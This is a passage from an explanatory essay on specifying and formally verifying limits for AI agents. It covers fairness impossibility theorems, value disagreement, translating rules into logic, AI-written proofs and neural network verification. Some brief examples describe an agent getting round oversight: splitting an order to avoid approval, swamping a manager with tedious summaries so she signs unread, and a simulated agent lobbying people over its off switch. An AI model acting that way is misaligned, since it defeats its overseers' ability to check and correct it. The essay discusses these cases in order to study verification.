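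The managers can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up equal precision or equal detection rates. A test with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups would have a precision of 94% for the young and 80% for the old. If the agent instead kept its precision at 80% for both, it would detect only 20% of the younger patients who can do without the drug. Thirty more packs per hundred younger patients would then go to people who would have recovered anyway.

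The same arithmetic explains a public dispute about COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and detection rates were equal for both groups, these reoffending rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

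Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for tools that give each person a probability. They require the probabilities to be accurate within each group, so that of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% turn out positive. They also require the average score y of the people who turn out positive to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score x of those who turn out negative. Accuracy makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

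$$p=p\,y+(1-p)\,x$$

If x and y are the same for two groups with different base rates, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

This conflict does block a guarantee, because no realistic predictor can satisfy all three of the managers' conditions. Better engineering would help only if it made the predictor perfect. A solver such as Z3 would find the contradiction only if the model included the base rates, because the conditions look compatible without them. If the managers give up one condition, a guarantee of the other two is possible again.

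Which condition to give up depends on what happens to the people the tool selects. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of every high-risk defendant, and the tool's false positive rate is 20% for one group and 5% for another. By Chouldechova's formula for this policy, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve 1.8 months longer on average than those in the second. If a high-risk rating led to extra support instead, the same false positives would do much less harm. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

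### Ranking every outcome

The fairness theorems are about predictions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, asks whether any acceptable objective exists for a system that affects how well people live and how many of them there are. An agent that divides a budget between fertility drugs and pain relief is a modest example. Eckersley draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that several plausible conditions on "better" can't all be true. One of the theorems uses four conditions, which apply when other things are equal:

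1. Some population in which everyone has an excellent life is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however many there are.
2. For any group of well-off people, there is a larger number of badly-off people such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
3. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
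4. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.

On a scale where 100 is an excellent life and 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living, the excellent population from the first condition might be a million people at 100. By the fourth condition, raising them to 101 and adding a huge crowd of people at 1 makes things no worse. If the crowd is large enough, the second condition makes it at least as good for everyone to be at 2. By the third condition, it would be better for everyone to be at 3. But by the first condition, the original population is at least as good as this last one, so the original population would have to be better than itself.

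Eckersley thinks that letting the system learn its objective from people doesn't avoid the problem, because people who hold these intuitions would produce the same cycle when they compared the populations two at a time. He also considers it irresponsible to build a system that rejects one condition while philosophers and the public disagree about which to reject. He proposes making the objective explicitly uncertain instead.

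In one version, the system may treat two outcomes as incomparable. It must do this for at least two of the four comparisons in the cycle, because if it left only one undecided, the other three would determine the answer. In the other version, the system assigns a probability to one outcome being better than another. Any definite ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. With four conditions, the system must assign at least one of them a 25% or greater chance of being violated. Eckersley suggests that the system act alone only when its best option is sufficiently likely to be better than the second best, and otherwise ask a person.

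Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that leaving options incomparable only postpones the problem. The system eventually has to act, and it must then use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person doesn't scale to millions of decisions. This is a fair criticism of uncertain objectives, but it applies less to limits. The hospital's limits only divide the agent's behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, so if nobody can say whether fertility treatment or pain relief is the better purchase, both can be acceptable.

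The cycle would affect only limits that depend on which outcome is better. The limit "Never choose an outcome when a better one is available", for instance, would forbid all four populations in the example. So Arrhenius's theorem rules out a proof that an agent always picks the best outcome by all four conditions, but not a proof that the agent never sends a patient record.

### The cost of agreement

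If people have to choose the values, they must also agree on them with one another and with the AI system. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this takes. In his framework, N participants, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The participants start with different beliefs and information. They take turns announcing the score they currently expect, and everyone who hears a score rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced a different one.

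Suppose a manager and the agent want to know whether buying 75 packs is acceptable. The purchase scores 1 (acceptable) if the hospital across town has a reserve or a new delivery is coming, and 0 (unacceptable) otherwise. The manager knows whether there is a reserve, the agent knows whether a delivery is coming, and each gives the other fact a 50% chance. In fact, there is no reserve and no delivery is coming. The manager announces her expected score, 0.5. She would have announced 1 if there were a reserve, so the agent learns that there isn't one. The agent then announces 0, so the manager learns that no delivery is coming. After these two messages, they agree.

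In general, the participants have agreed when, for every objective and every pair of participants i and k,

$$\Pr\big(\,|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]|\le\varepsilon\,\big)>1-\delta$$

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching this point needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

$$M\,N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

Doubling the number of objectives therefore doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. The bound holds even if everyone is perfectly rational, has unlimited computing power and reports honestly. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that designers should look for a small set that people can agree on. He proposes the five utilities for a correctable assistant described in the section on objectives and limits.

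The bound supports this conclusion less strongly than it may seem. With 500 objectives, ten participants and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 330,000 bits, up to a constant factor. If each bit required a one-minute yes-or-no judgement from a person, the total would be about 5,500 hours, which a national health service could manage. The time needed becomes impractical only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if every state of the world needs its own.

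The number of states, D, seems to be the bigger obstacle. Nayebi's method for reaching agreement needs on the order of

$$M N^2 D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, and he proves that a broad class of methods can't avoid a cost proportional to D when the participants start with different beliefs. As in model checking, D quickly becomes enormous as the number of relevant facts grows. Participants who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling have a further problem with rare events. If their beliefs differ only about something that happens once in a million cases, they may need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

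The framework also leaves out much of what people mean by a conflict of values. All participants use the same scoring function and differ only in their beliefs about the world. The model can't represent two managers who know every fact about the shortage but still disagree about what their hospital owes its neighbour, unless the "state of the world" includes the answer to that moral question. Nayebi presents his model as a best case, and such disagreements would presumably make matters worse.

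Another difficulty with limiting the specification to matters on which most people agree is that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites studies of data in which people choose between two AI responses. In a substantial share of cases, the stated principles conflict or favour neither response. Almost everyone supports both patient privacy and the prevention of serious harm, but these principles don't settle whether to give the supplier a patient's details in return for an emergency drug. A precise rule such as the £10,000 threshold avoids this problem, but people are likely to agree on far fewer precise rules than general principles.

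### Values that shift while the system runs

Even a limit that everyone accepts today may lose its meaning. Spizzirri argues that a fixed specification of values will fail because AI systems change the world people wrote it for. In his example, a system at first has consent if the user explicitly approves an action. After the system has provided years of friendly and useful service, the user may approve things she would have refused from a stranger, and her approval then no longer protects her.

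The same could happen to the hospital's second limit. In the first month, a manager reads every large order before signing it. The agent makes no mistakes, so by the second year she signs forty orders a minute without opening them. The formula for the approval limit is still true on every run and the proof is still correct, but nobody is checking the orders any more.

An AI system may change the preferences by which people later judge it, a related effect that Großmann calls "performative target shift." For example, widespread contact with AI systems could gradually make people more willing to let these systems act on their own. A system could then satisfy people's values partly because it had changed them.

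Spizzirri thinks that having the managers update the specification is the right direction, but that current practice "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. He wants systems whose values, including the concepts behind them, keep developing through contact with people. He admits that verifying that such a system works as intended would be at least as hard. This is a serious drawback for a formal guarantee, since a proof needs a specification that stays the same for as long as the proof is supposed to apply.

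For the hospital, frequent updates seem good enough. The managers could review the limits every month and have the agent stop ordering until someone has verified it against the new version. The guarantee would then carry a date. The managers could also measure the drift by occasionally adding an obviously wrong order to the queue and checking whether anyone rejects it. Spizzirri considers fixed specifications often adequate for narrow, closely monitored tools, and Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. Their arguments count mainly against a permanent guarantee for a system with broad freedom to act.

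A proof can show that only managers can change the £10,000 threshold, but it is much harder to show that the agent doesn't influence their decision, since they probably rely on its reports to judge whether the threshold is too low. Holtman's simulated factory agent similarly lobbied people over when they would press its button.

### Who makes the choice?

Most of these conflicts leave several consistent specifications to choose from, so some philosophers ask who should choose and how. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to discover the true ones. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into the view that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes. It argues that the people a system affects deserve a justification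 they can accept, and that neither "follow the user's intentions" nor "be helpful, honest and harmless" provides one.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Spizzirri adds that philosophers also disagree about the right procedure. Both points are correct. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Those who chose a principle for an AI system without knowing what their own position would be favoured the worst-off more often than those who knew their position. So two hospitals could consult the same public in different ways and end up with different limits for their AI systems.

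Bargaining among the people affected can give yet another answer. Suppose two hospitals could each use all 100 available packs. Without an agreement, the first would get 60 because it is richer, the second would get 20, and a trader would take the rest. John Nash's standard solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains. If each pack is worth the same to either hospital, they split the trader's 20 packs equally and end up with 70 and 30, so the richer hospital keeps its advantage. People who didn't know which hospital they would need might well prefer 50 each. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin similarly suggest basing agreements about AI on impartial deliberation.

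A less ambitious option is for each institution to set limits for its own systems. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses public health officials as a model. It argues that people accept these officials' controversial decisions because elected bodies indirectly oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasons, which others can contest. A hospital already has a board, regulators and a complaints procedure, so it could adopt limits for its AI agent much as it adopts rules for its staff. A formal proof would show the board that the agent stays within those limits, but it would add nothing to the limits' authority.

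But separate limits can still contradict each other, even when each is consistent on its own. Suppose each of the two hospitals verifies that its agent will always keep at least 60 packs in stock, assuming that suppliers can deliver them. Each proof is correct, but if the region has only 100 packs, at least one of the assumptions is false. Neither hospital can fix this by improving its own agent or proof. They would have to agree on a joint limit, or the health ministry would have to impose one.

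## From human intent to a formal statement

If the two hospitals did agree on a joint limit, somebody would still have to turn its wording into a formula, and the meaning can change on the way. Even the hospital's rule about large orders is harder to translate than it looks. The managers wrote that a person must approve any order above £10,000 before it goes out. A natural translation uses an operator for the past, "once", which is true if something holds now or held at any earlier step:

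$$G\,(\mathit{large}\rightarrow \mathit{once}\;\mathit{approve})$$

A single approval in January satisfies this formula permanently, as with the first "until" formula in the section on logic. The fix there was to require a new approval after every large order.

That remedy doesn't tie the approval to the order. A manager could approve £12,000 of gloves, and the agent could then send an order for £50,000 of antibiotics. The next attempt therefore names the order. Let $\mathit{large}_o$ mean that the agent sends order o and that o is above £10,000. Then, for every order o,

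$$G\,(\mathit{large}_o\rightarrow \mathit{once}\;\mathit{approve}_o)$$

If o is only an order number, the agent could change the quantity after the manager has signed, so o has to stand for the whole text of the order, including its number. Even then, software that resends after a time-out could deliver the same order twice on one approval, which the "fresh approval" formula would have caught. So the formula also has to forbid sending the order again:

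$$G\,\big(\mathit{large}_o\rightarrow (\mathit{once}\;\mathit{approve}_o\;\wedge\;X\,G\,\neg\mathit{large}_o)\big)$$

Now the agent isn't allowed to resend an order that got lost on the network, although the managers would want it to. The original sentence doesn't say whether "send" means the attempt or the arrival, so somebody has to decide. The managers had probably never thought about it.

The privacy limit is even harder to formalize. $G\,\neg\mathit{record}$ doesn't rule out an order for a single dose of a rare drug, which reveals a diagnosis without containing a record. One could cover such cases by requiring that if two runs differ only in one patient's diagnosis, the supplier receives the same orders in both. This requirement isn't a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because the leak may be detectable only by comparing the two runs. Ordinary temporal logic can't express it,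 since its formulas are evaluated on one run at a time. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes the general point about TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems, that a property must be stated before it can be verified, and some properties can't be expressed in TLA+.

The comparison is also too strict, because a hospital has to order different medicines for different illnesses. The managers would have to specify how much a supplier may learn, and their rule contains nothing about that.

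### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

All the formulas for the approval limit are well-formed, so a model checker would accept any of them. A program can detect a missing bracket by checking the formula against the language's written grammar, but it can't detect a wrong meaning in the same way, because nobody has written the intended meaning in a form that a program could compare with the formula.

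Language models are much better at getting the grammar of a formal statement right than its meaning, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies. On one benchmark it cites, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. A PDDL description lists what is true at the start, what each action requires and changes, and the goal. Suppose a nurse asks for antibiotics on wards 1, 2 and 3, and the model writes a goal that mentions only ward 1. The description is valid PDDL, and a planner finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, but wards 2 and 3 get no antibiotics.

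These percentages probably understate what current models can do, since the review's two entries on planning languages date from 2022 and 2025. They also concern planning problems in general, not safety limits. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade of certainty to seven of their nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies. Even so, translation would have to improve greatly before people could stop checking it. If a model translated 99% of rules correctly and its errors were independent, a set of 50 rules would still have about a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake.

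Specialists also make mistakes when they translate intent into a formal statement. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs together with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Using AI agents built on three models, they found reference specifications that were arguably wrong in 80 of 161 entries. The benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. These errors are only arguable because people can disagree about what an English description meant, which is part of the problem. A model that matched a wrong reference would still score well for repeating the error.

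### FormalJudge: from a request to a verdict

One response is to give the language model smaller questions. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, built a system that judges whether an agent's recorded run met the user's requirements. It works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the request down into simple facts that need checking.
2. An ordinary program reads the facts that appear as structured data, such as prices and dates, and the language model supplies the rest.
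3. The system writes conditions on these facts in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs.
4. The solver Z3 decides whether all the conditions are true together.

In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The system extracts a total of 750, a budget of 800 and the two dates, and then checks

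$$750\le 800\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathit{flight}\rightarrow(\mathit{checkin}\ge\mathit{arrival})$$

The first condition is true and the second is false, so the run correctly fails. But the second condition mistranslates the request. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival, and the formula also accepts one that starts later. A booking from 20 March would pass, leaving the traveller with nowhere to sleep for four nights. This toy example shows how easily careful readers can miss such an error, since the formula gives the right verdict in the one case shown.

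Dividing the work this way seems to help. Zhou and colleagues report that their system improved accuracy by an average of 16.6% over language models that judge runs directly, and it also beat a model that wrote Python scripts to do the checking. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it detected deception by agents ten times larger with over 90% accuracy. When agents received its feedback and tried again, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. However, an agent that revises its bookings until the formulas are true would also stop revising once it had the hotel booking that starts on 20 March.

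"Accuracy" here means agreement with other AI models. Three frontier models each judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. If all three misread a requirement in the same way, a system that made the same mistake would score as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the three and also the judge in the main experiment, which makes shared misreadings more likely.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "proof" implies. Every fact has a fixed value before Z3 runs, so Z3 does little more than arithmetic and simple logic. The verdict covers a single recorded run and depends on the language model's answers to questions such as whether a message contains a patient record.

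### Checking the specification itself

People can test a formula much as they test a program. The first thing to check is whether the formula is true only because its condition never occurs. "If the agent sends a large order, then …" is true of any run without large orders. Suppose the software records prices in thousands of pounds, but the formula compares them with 10,000. No order ever counts as large, so the checker reports success on all the approval formulas. An engineer can catch this by using the checker to search for a run in which the agent sends a large order with proper approval. If the model contains no such run, the success means nothing. Contradictory assumptions, like those in Chisholm's paradox, also make success meaningless.

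Engineers can also break the system on purpose and see whether the formula becomes false. The table shows the results this test would give for the translations of the approval rule.

| Deliberate fault | Any earlier approval | Fresh approval each time | Approval of this order | Approval of this order, sent once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never asks for approval | caught | caught | caught | caught |
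| It uses January's approval for every later order | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| It gets approval for gloves and sends antibiotics | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| It sends an approved order twice | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| It splits an £18,000 order into two of £9,000 | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The third formula misses the repeated order that the second catches, even though it looks like an improvement. None of the formulas catches the split order, and an engineer would find that out only by thinking of the trick and adding it to the list of faults.

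A third check is to have two people, or two models, translate the rule separately and let a solver search for a run on which the two translations disagree. For the Paris trip, the solver would compare "check-in on the day of arrival" with "check-in on that day or later" and might find a hotel booking that starts on 17 March. The user can say whether that booking is acceptable without reading any logic. A manager can likewise answer, "You approved a £12,000 order in January. May the agent send one for £50,000 in June?" If the solver proves that no such run exists, the translations are equivalent, though they may still share a mistake.

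Reviewers who read the formal language can compare it with the prose line by line. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes setting the English theorems from a cryptography paper next to their Lean versions, which made the review much easier. The work also led to a correction in the English, which had claimed a perfect form of secrecy for a protocol that offered only a slightly weaker, statistical form.

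When a specification describes something that already exists, engineers can test it against the original. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. So far, 4,071 functions have passed. Testing works well here because Python has no precise written definition, and in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does.

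The hospital has no such program to compare with, but its managers could run the approval formula over five years of archived orders and review every case where the result differed from the staff's decision. This would probably reveal the time-out problem, since lost orders are common. It would not reveal tricks that no human purchasing officer ever tried.

### Proofs have become cheap

Until recently, the work of proving overshadowed the difficulty of writing the formal statement. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers behind the seL4 kernel spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation, and that their proofs had more than 20 times as many lines as the code. He expects language models to take over much of that labour, because once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like as long as one exists. A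 proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so people can rely on a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. No one could read it all, and no one needs to in order to trust the result, but someone has to make sure that the final theorem is Fermat's. A program compared its statement with the one in Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared library, and the two matched.

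Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, describes a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified although no human yet understood how it worked.

Mathematicians had agreed on the statements of both theorems long before anyone proved them. Software rarely has such a statement, but for one important class of requirement, engineers have already written thousands in the form of fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library and check whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used these tests to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Each test already defines what counts as a failure, so the researchers could replace "for these random inputs" with "for every input".

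According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the exact claim is that, for each of 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are about $2^{512{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing can cover only a negligible share. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines and says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat.

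The theorems are about compiled code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. They assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux behaves. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading other libraries while the program runs), and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. The proofs don't automatically apply to the same library compiled for the Intel or Arm processor in a hospital's server.

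Omissions like these matter in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The program's own code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

A larger limitation is that "doesn't crash" is a very weak requirement. An image library that returned a grey square for every file would satisfy it. The project could scale to 123 libraries because the same requirement suits all of them, but what a library should compute differs each time. The researchers needed much richer specifications for the part of the project that dealt with correct output. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. When the interpreter was compared with real Python on more than 1.7 million random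 programs, about 850 gave different results, all in known edge cases.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions now that proofs are so easy to produce. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the people who write the proofs report the same. Succinct, for example, found it harder to write the definitions that a reader has to trust than to prove the theorems.

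Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that readers could once reasonably assume a proved theorem wasn't trivial. A proof took years, a researcher's reputation depended on it, reviewers examined the theorem, and other people built on the result. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and no community of reviewers has grown at that rate. He would drop the phrase "formally verified" and have people state which properties of which program they have proved, and what they assumed.

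If an AI system also writes the specification, its mistakes limit how much assurance the proof can give. Suppose the managers are 90% sure that an AI-written formula captures their rule. Then even a flawless proof can't by itself make them more than 90% sure that the agent follows their intended rule. Using more computing power on the proof doesn't raise that limit, but spending an hour on examples like the January approval might.

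### Rules that developers leave in prose

The companies that build the leading models write the models' limits in ordinary language, so a proof would have no formula to work with. Examples are Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026. Dantas and colleagues class an earlier constitution of this kind, with 58 principles, as a specification that training turns into soft constraints.

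Under one clause in Anthropic's document, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight. The obvious formal translation is $G\,\neg\mathit{undermine}$ ("Claude never undermines oversight"), but its meaning depends on how the predicate $\mathit{undermine}$ is defined.

A narrow definition could list three acts: changing the approval log, disabling the off switch and sending a large order before a manager has signed it. Engineers could plausibly prove that a hospital's ordering software prevents all three. But the agent could still send the manager forty accurate, tedious summaries late on a Friday, knowing that she will approve them unread. A broad definition could cover any action that makes a manager less likely to step in. An agent that made no mistakes for a year would then violate the rule, because its record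 would lead managers to stop reading the orders, as happened in the previous section.

The formula also omits "appropriate", which excludes a thief who has stolen a manager's password, and "generally", which allows for exceptions that nobody has listed. OpenAI's document similarly treats instructions as *ordinarily* the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI says it relies less on detailed rules because capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

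Keles points out that engineers can define precisely when an engine does its job correctly, but have no formula for a comfortable car seat. He thinks software becomes more like the seat the closer it gets to its users. If he is right, it makes sense for the hospital to formalise the log, the off switch and the signature, and leave the rest of the clause in prose. A well-trained agent might recognise both the tedious summaries and the stolen password as problems, but nobody could prove in advance that it would.

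## Proving what a trained network will do

Researchers can prove some facts in advance about how a trained network will behave, provided that someone can describe both the situations and the acceptable responses in numbers. After training, a neural network is a fixed function f. It passes a list of numbers through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear step between the layers, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neural network verification means proving that for every input x in a chosen set X, the output lies in a permitted set Y:

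$$\forall x\in X:\; f(x)\in Y$$

Suppose the hospital's agent uses a small network to forecast demand for an antibiotic from the number of patients, the season and last week's orders. Verification could show that the forecast stays between 0 and 2,000 packs for every combination of these inputs within given ranges.

### Bounds, lines and cases

The following network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

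$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, carries a lower and an upper bound through each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The method is sound because the computed range always contains the true one, but here the range is too wide to prove the claim. It is too wide because the calculation allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1, which is impossible since each input would have to be larger than the other.

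Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and $y=x_1-x_2\le 1$. If $x_2>x_1$, then $h_1=0$ and $y=x_2-x_1\le 1$. So $y$ never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

Every ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of these cases. It adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some ReLUs have the wrong output, and then repairs the ReLUs one at a time. It splits a ReLU into separate cases only when that ReLU keeps needing repair.

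Newer tools get further before they split because they carry straight lines instead of single numbers. Let $d=x_1-x_2$. For d between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) never rises above the line (d + 1)/2, and ReLU(−d) never rises above (1 − d)/2. Adding the two lines gives

$$y\;\le\;\frac{d+1}{2}+\frac{1-d}{2}=1$$

This proves the claim without any split, because d cancels out. Such lines don't always give the exact bound, however. The function ReLU(d) − 2 ReLU(d − ½) has a maximum of ½, at d = ½, but the best upper bound the lines give is 0.75. If the tool splits at d = 0, the same method proves the exact bound of ½.

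Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine this kind of bound propagation with splitting and run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, searches for the best slopes of the lines (the α part) and feeds the information from each split back into the bounds (the β part).

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

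Aircraft collision avoidance is the classic test case. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the situation of two aircraft and produce five scores, one for each advice option, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten standard properties is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. There are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

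When a network has only five inputs, a tool can check a whole region of possible flight situations. An image network has thousands of inputs, so the property usually covers only tiny changes to one picture. The table shows five of the competition's benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool has to prove | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences keep their class | 20 seconds |
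| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a region | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to every pixel | 100 seconds |
| Residual network for photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The same | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, a larger image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average |

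In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The total is weak evidence of how the tools perform on large networks, because almost a third of the problems came from the text classifiers, which are among the smallest networks, and only 18 came from VGG-16.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, remain especially difficult to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the two vision transformers in the table. These models have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property allows each pixel value to change by 1/255, one step on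 the usual brightness scale. A language model with a billion parameters, small by today's standards, is about 13,000 times as large as the bigger of the two. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies and also found that scaling to large, complex models is a persistent problem.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but training it to withstand larger changes to its input lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object. One classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, labelled 84% of the images correctly, and a verifier proved for 66% of the images that the label would stay correct under such changes. With training for changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were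 still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

Some verifiers return wrong answers. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, does not appear in the list of tools with wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the help of Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check, which seems especially sensible now that AI can help researchers write a competitive verifier so quickly.

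Many verification algorithms treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the hardware rounds after each operation, so near the edge of the permitted set the real network can violate a property that holds for the idealised one. The organisers therefore fixed one software version for checking counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on such details.

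For the hospital, the most useful news from 2026 may be VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for writing properties, which can express properties that involve several runs of the same network. For instance, one could require that the demand forecast never falls when the number of patients rises and everything else stays the same, or that two inputs that differ only in a patient's diagnosis lead to the same message to the supplier. The previous section showed that ordinary temporal logic can't state this kind of comparison.

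Proving the collision avoidance property doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart, because the property concerns only the advice. A proof about McCarthy's landing program has the same limit. Sasaki and colleagues describe a companion competition for closed-loop questions, in which the tool must also model the surroundings the network acts on.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Faster tools won't remove the worst cases, because deciding whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network break a rule is NP-complete. A violating input is easy to check once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

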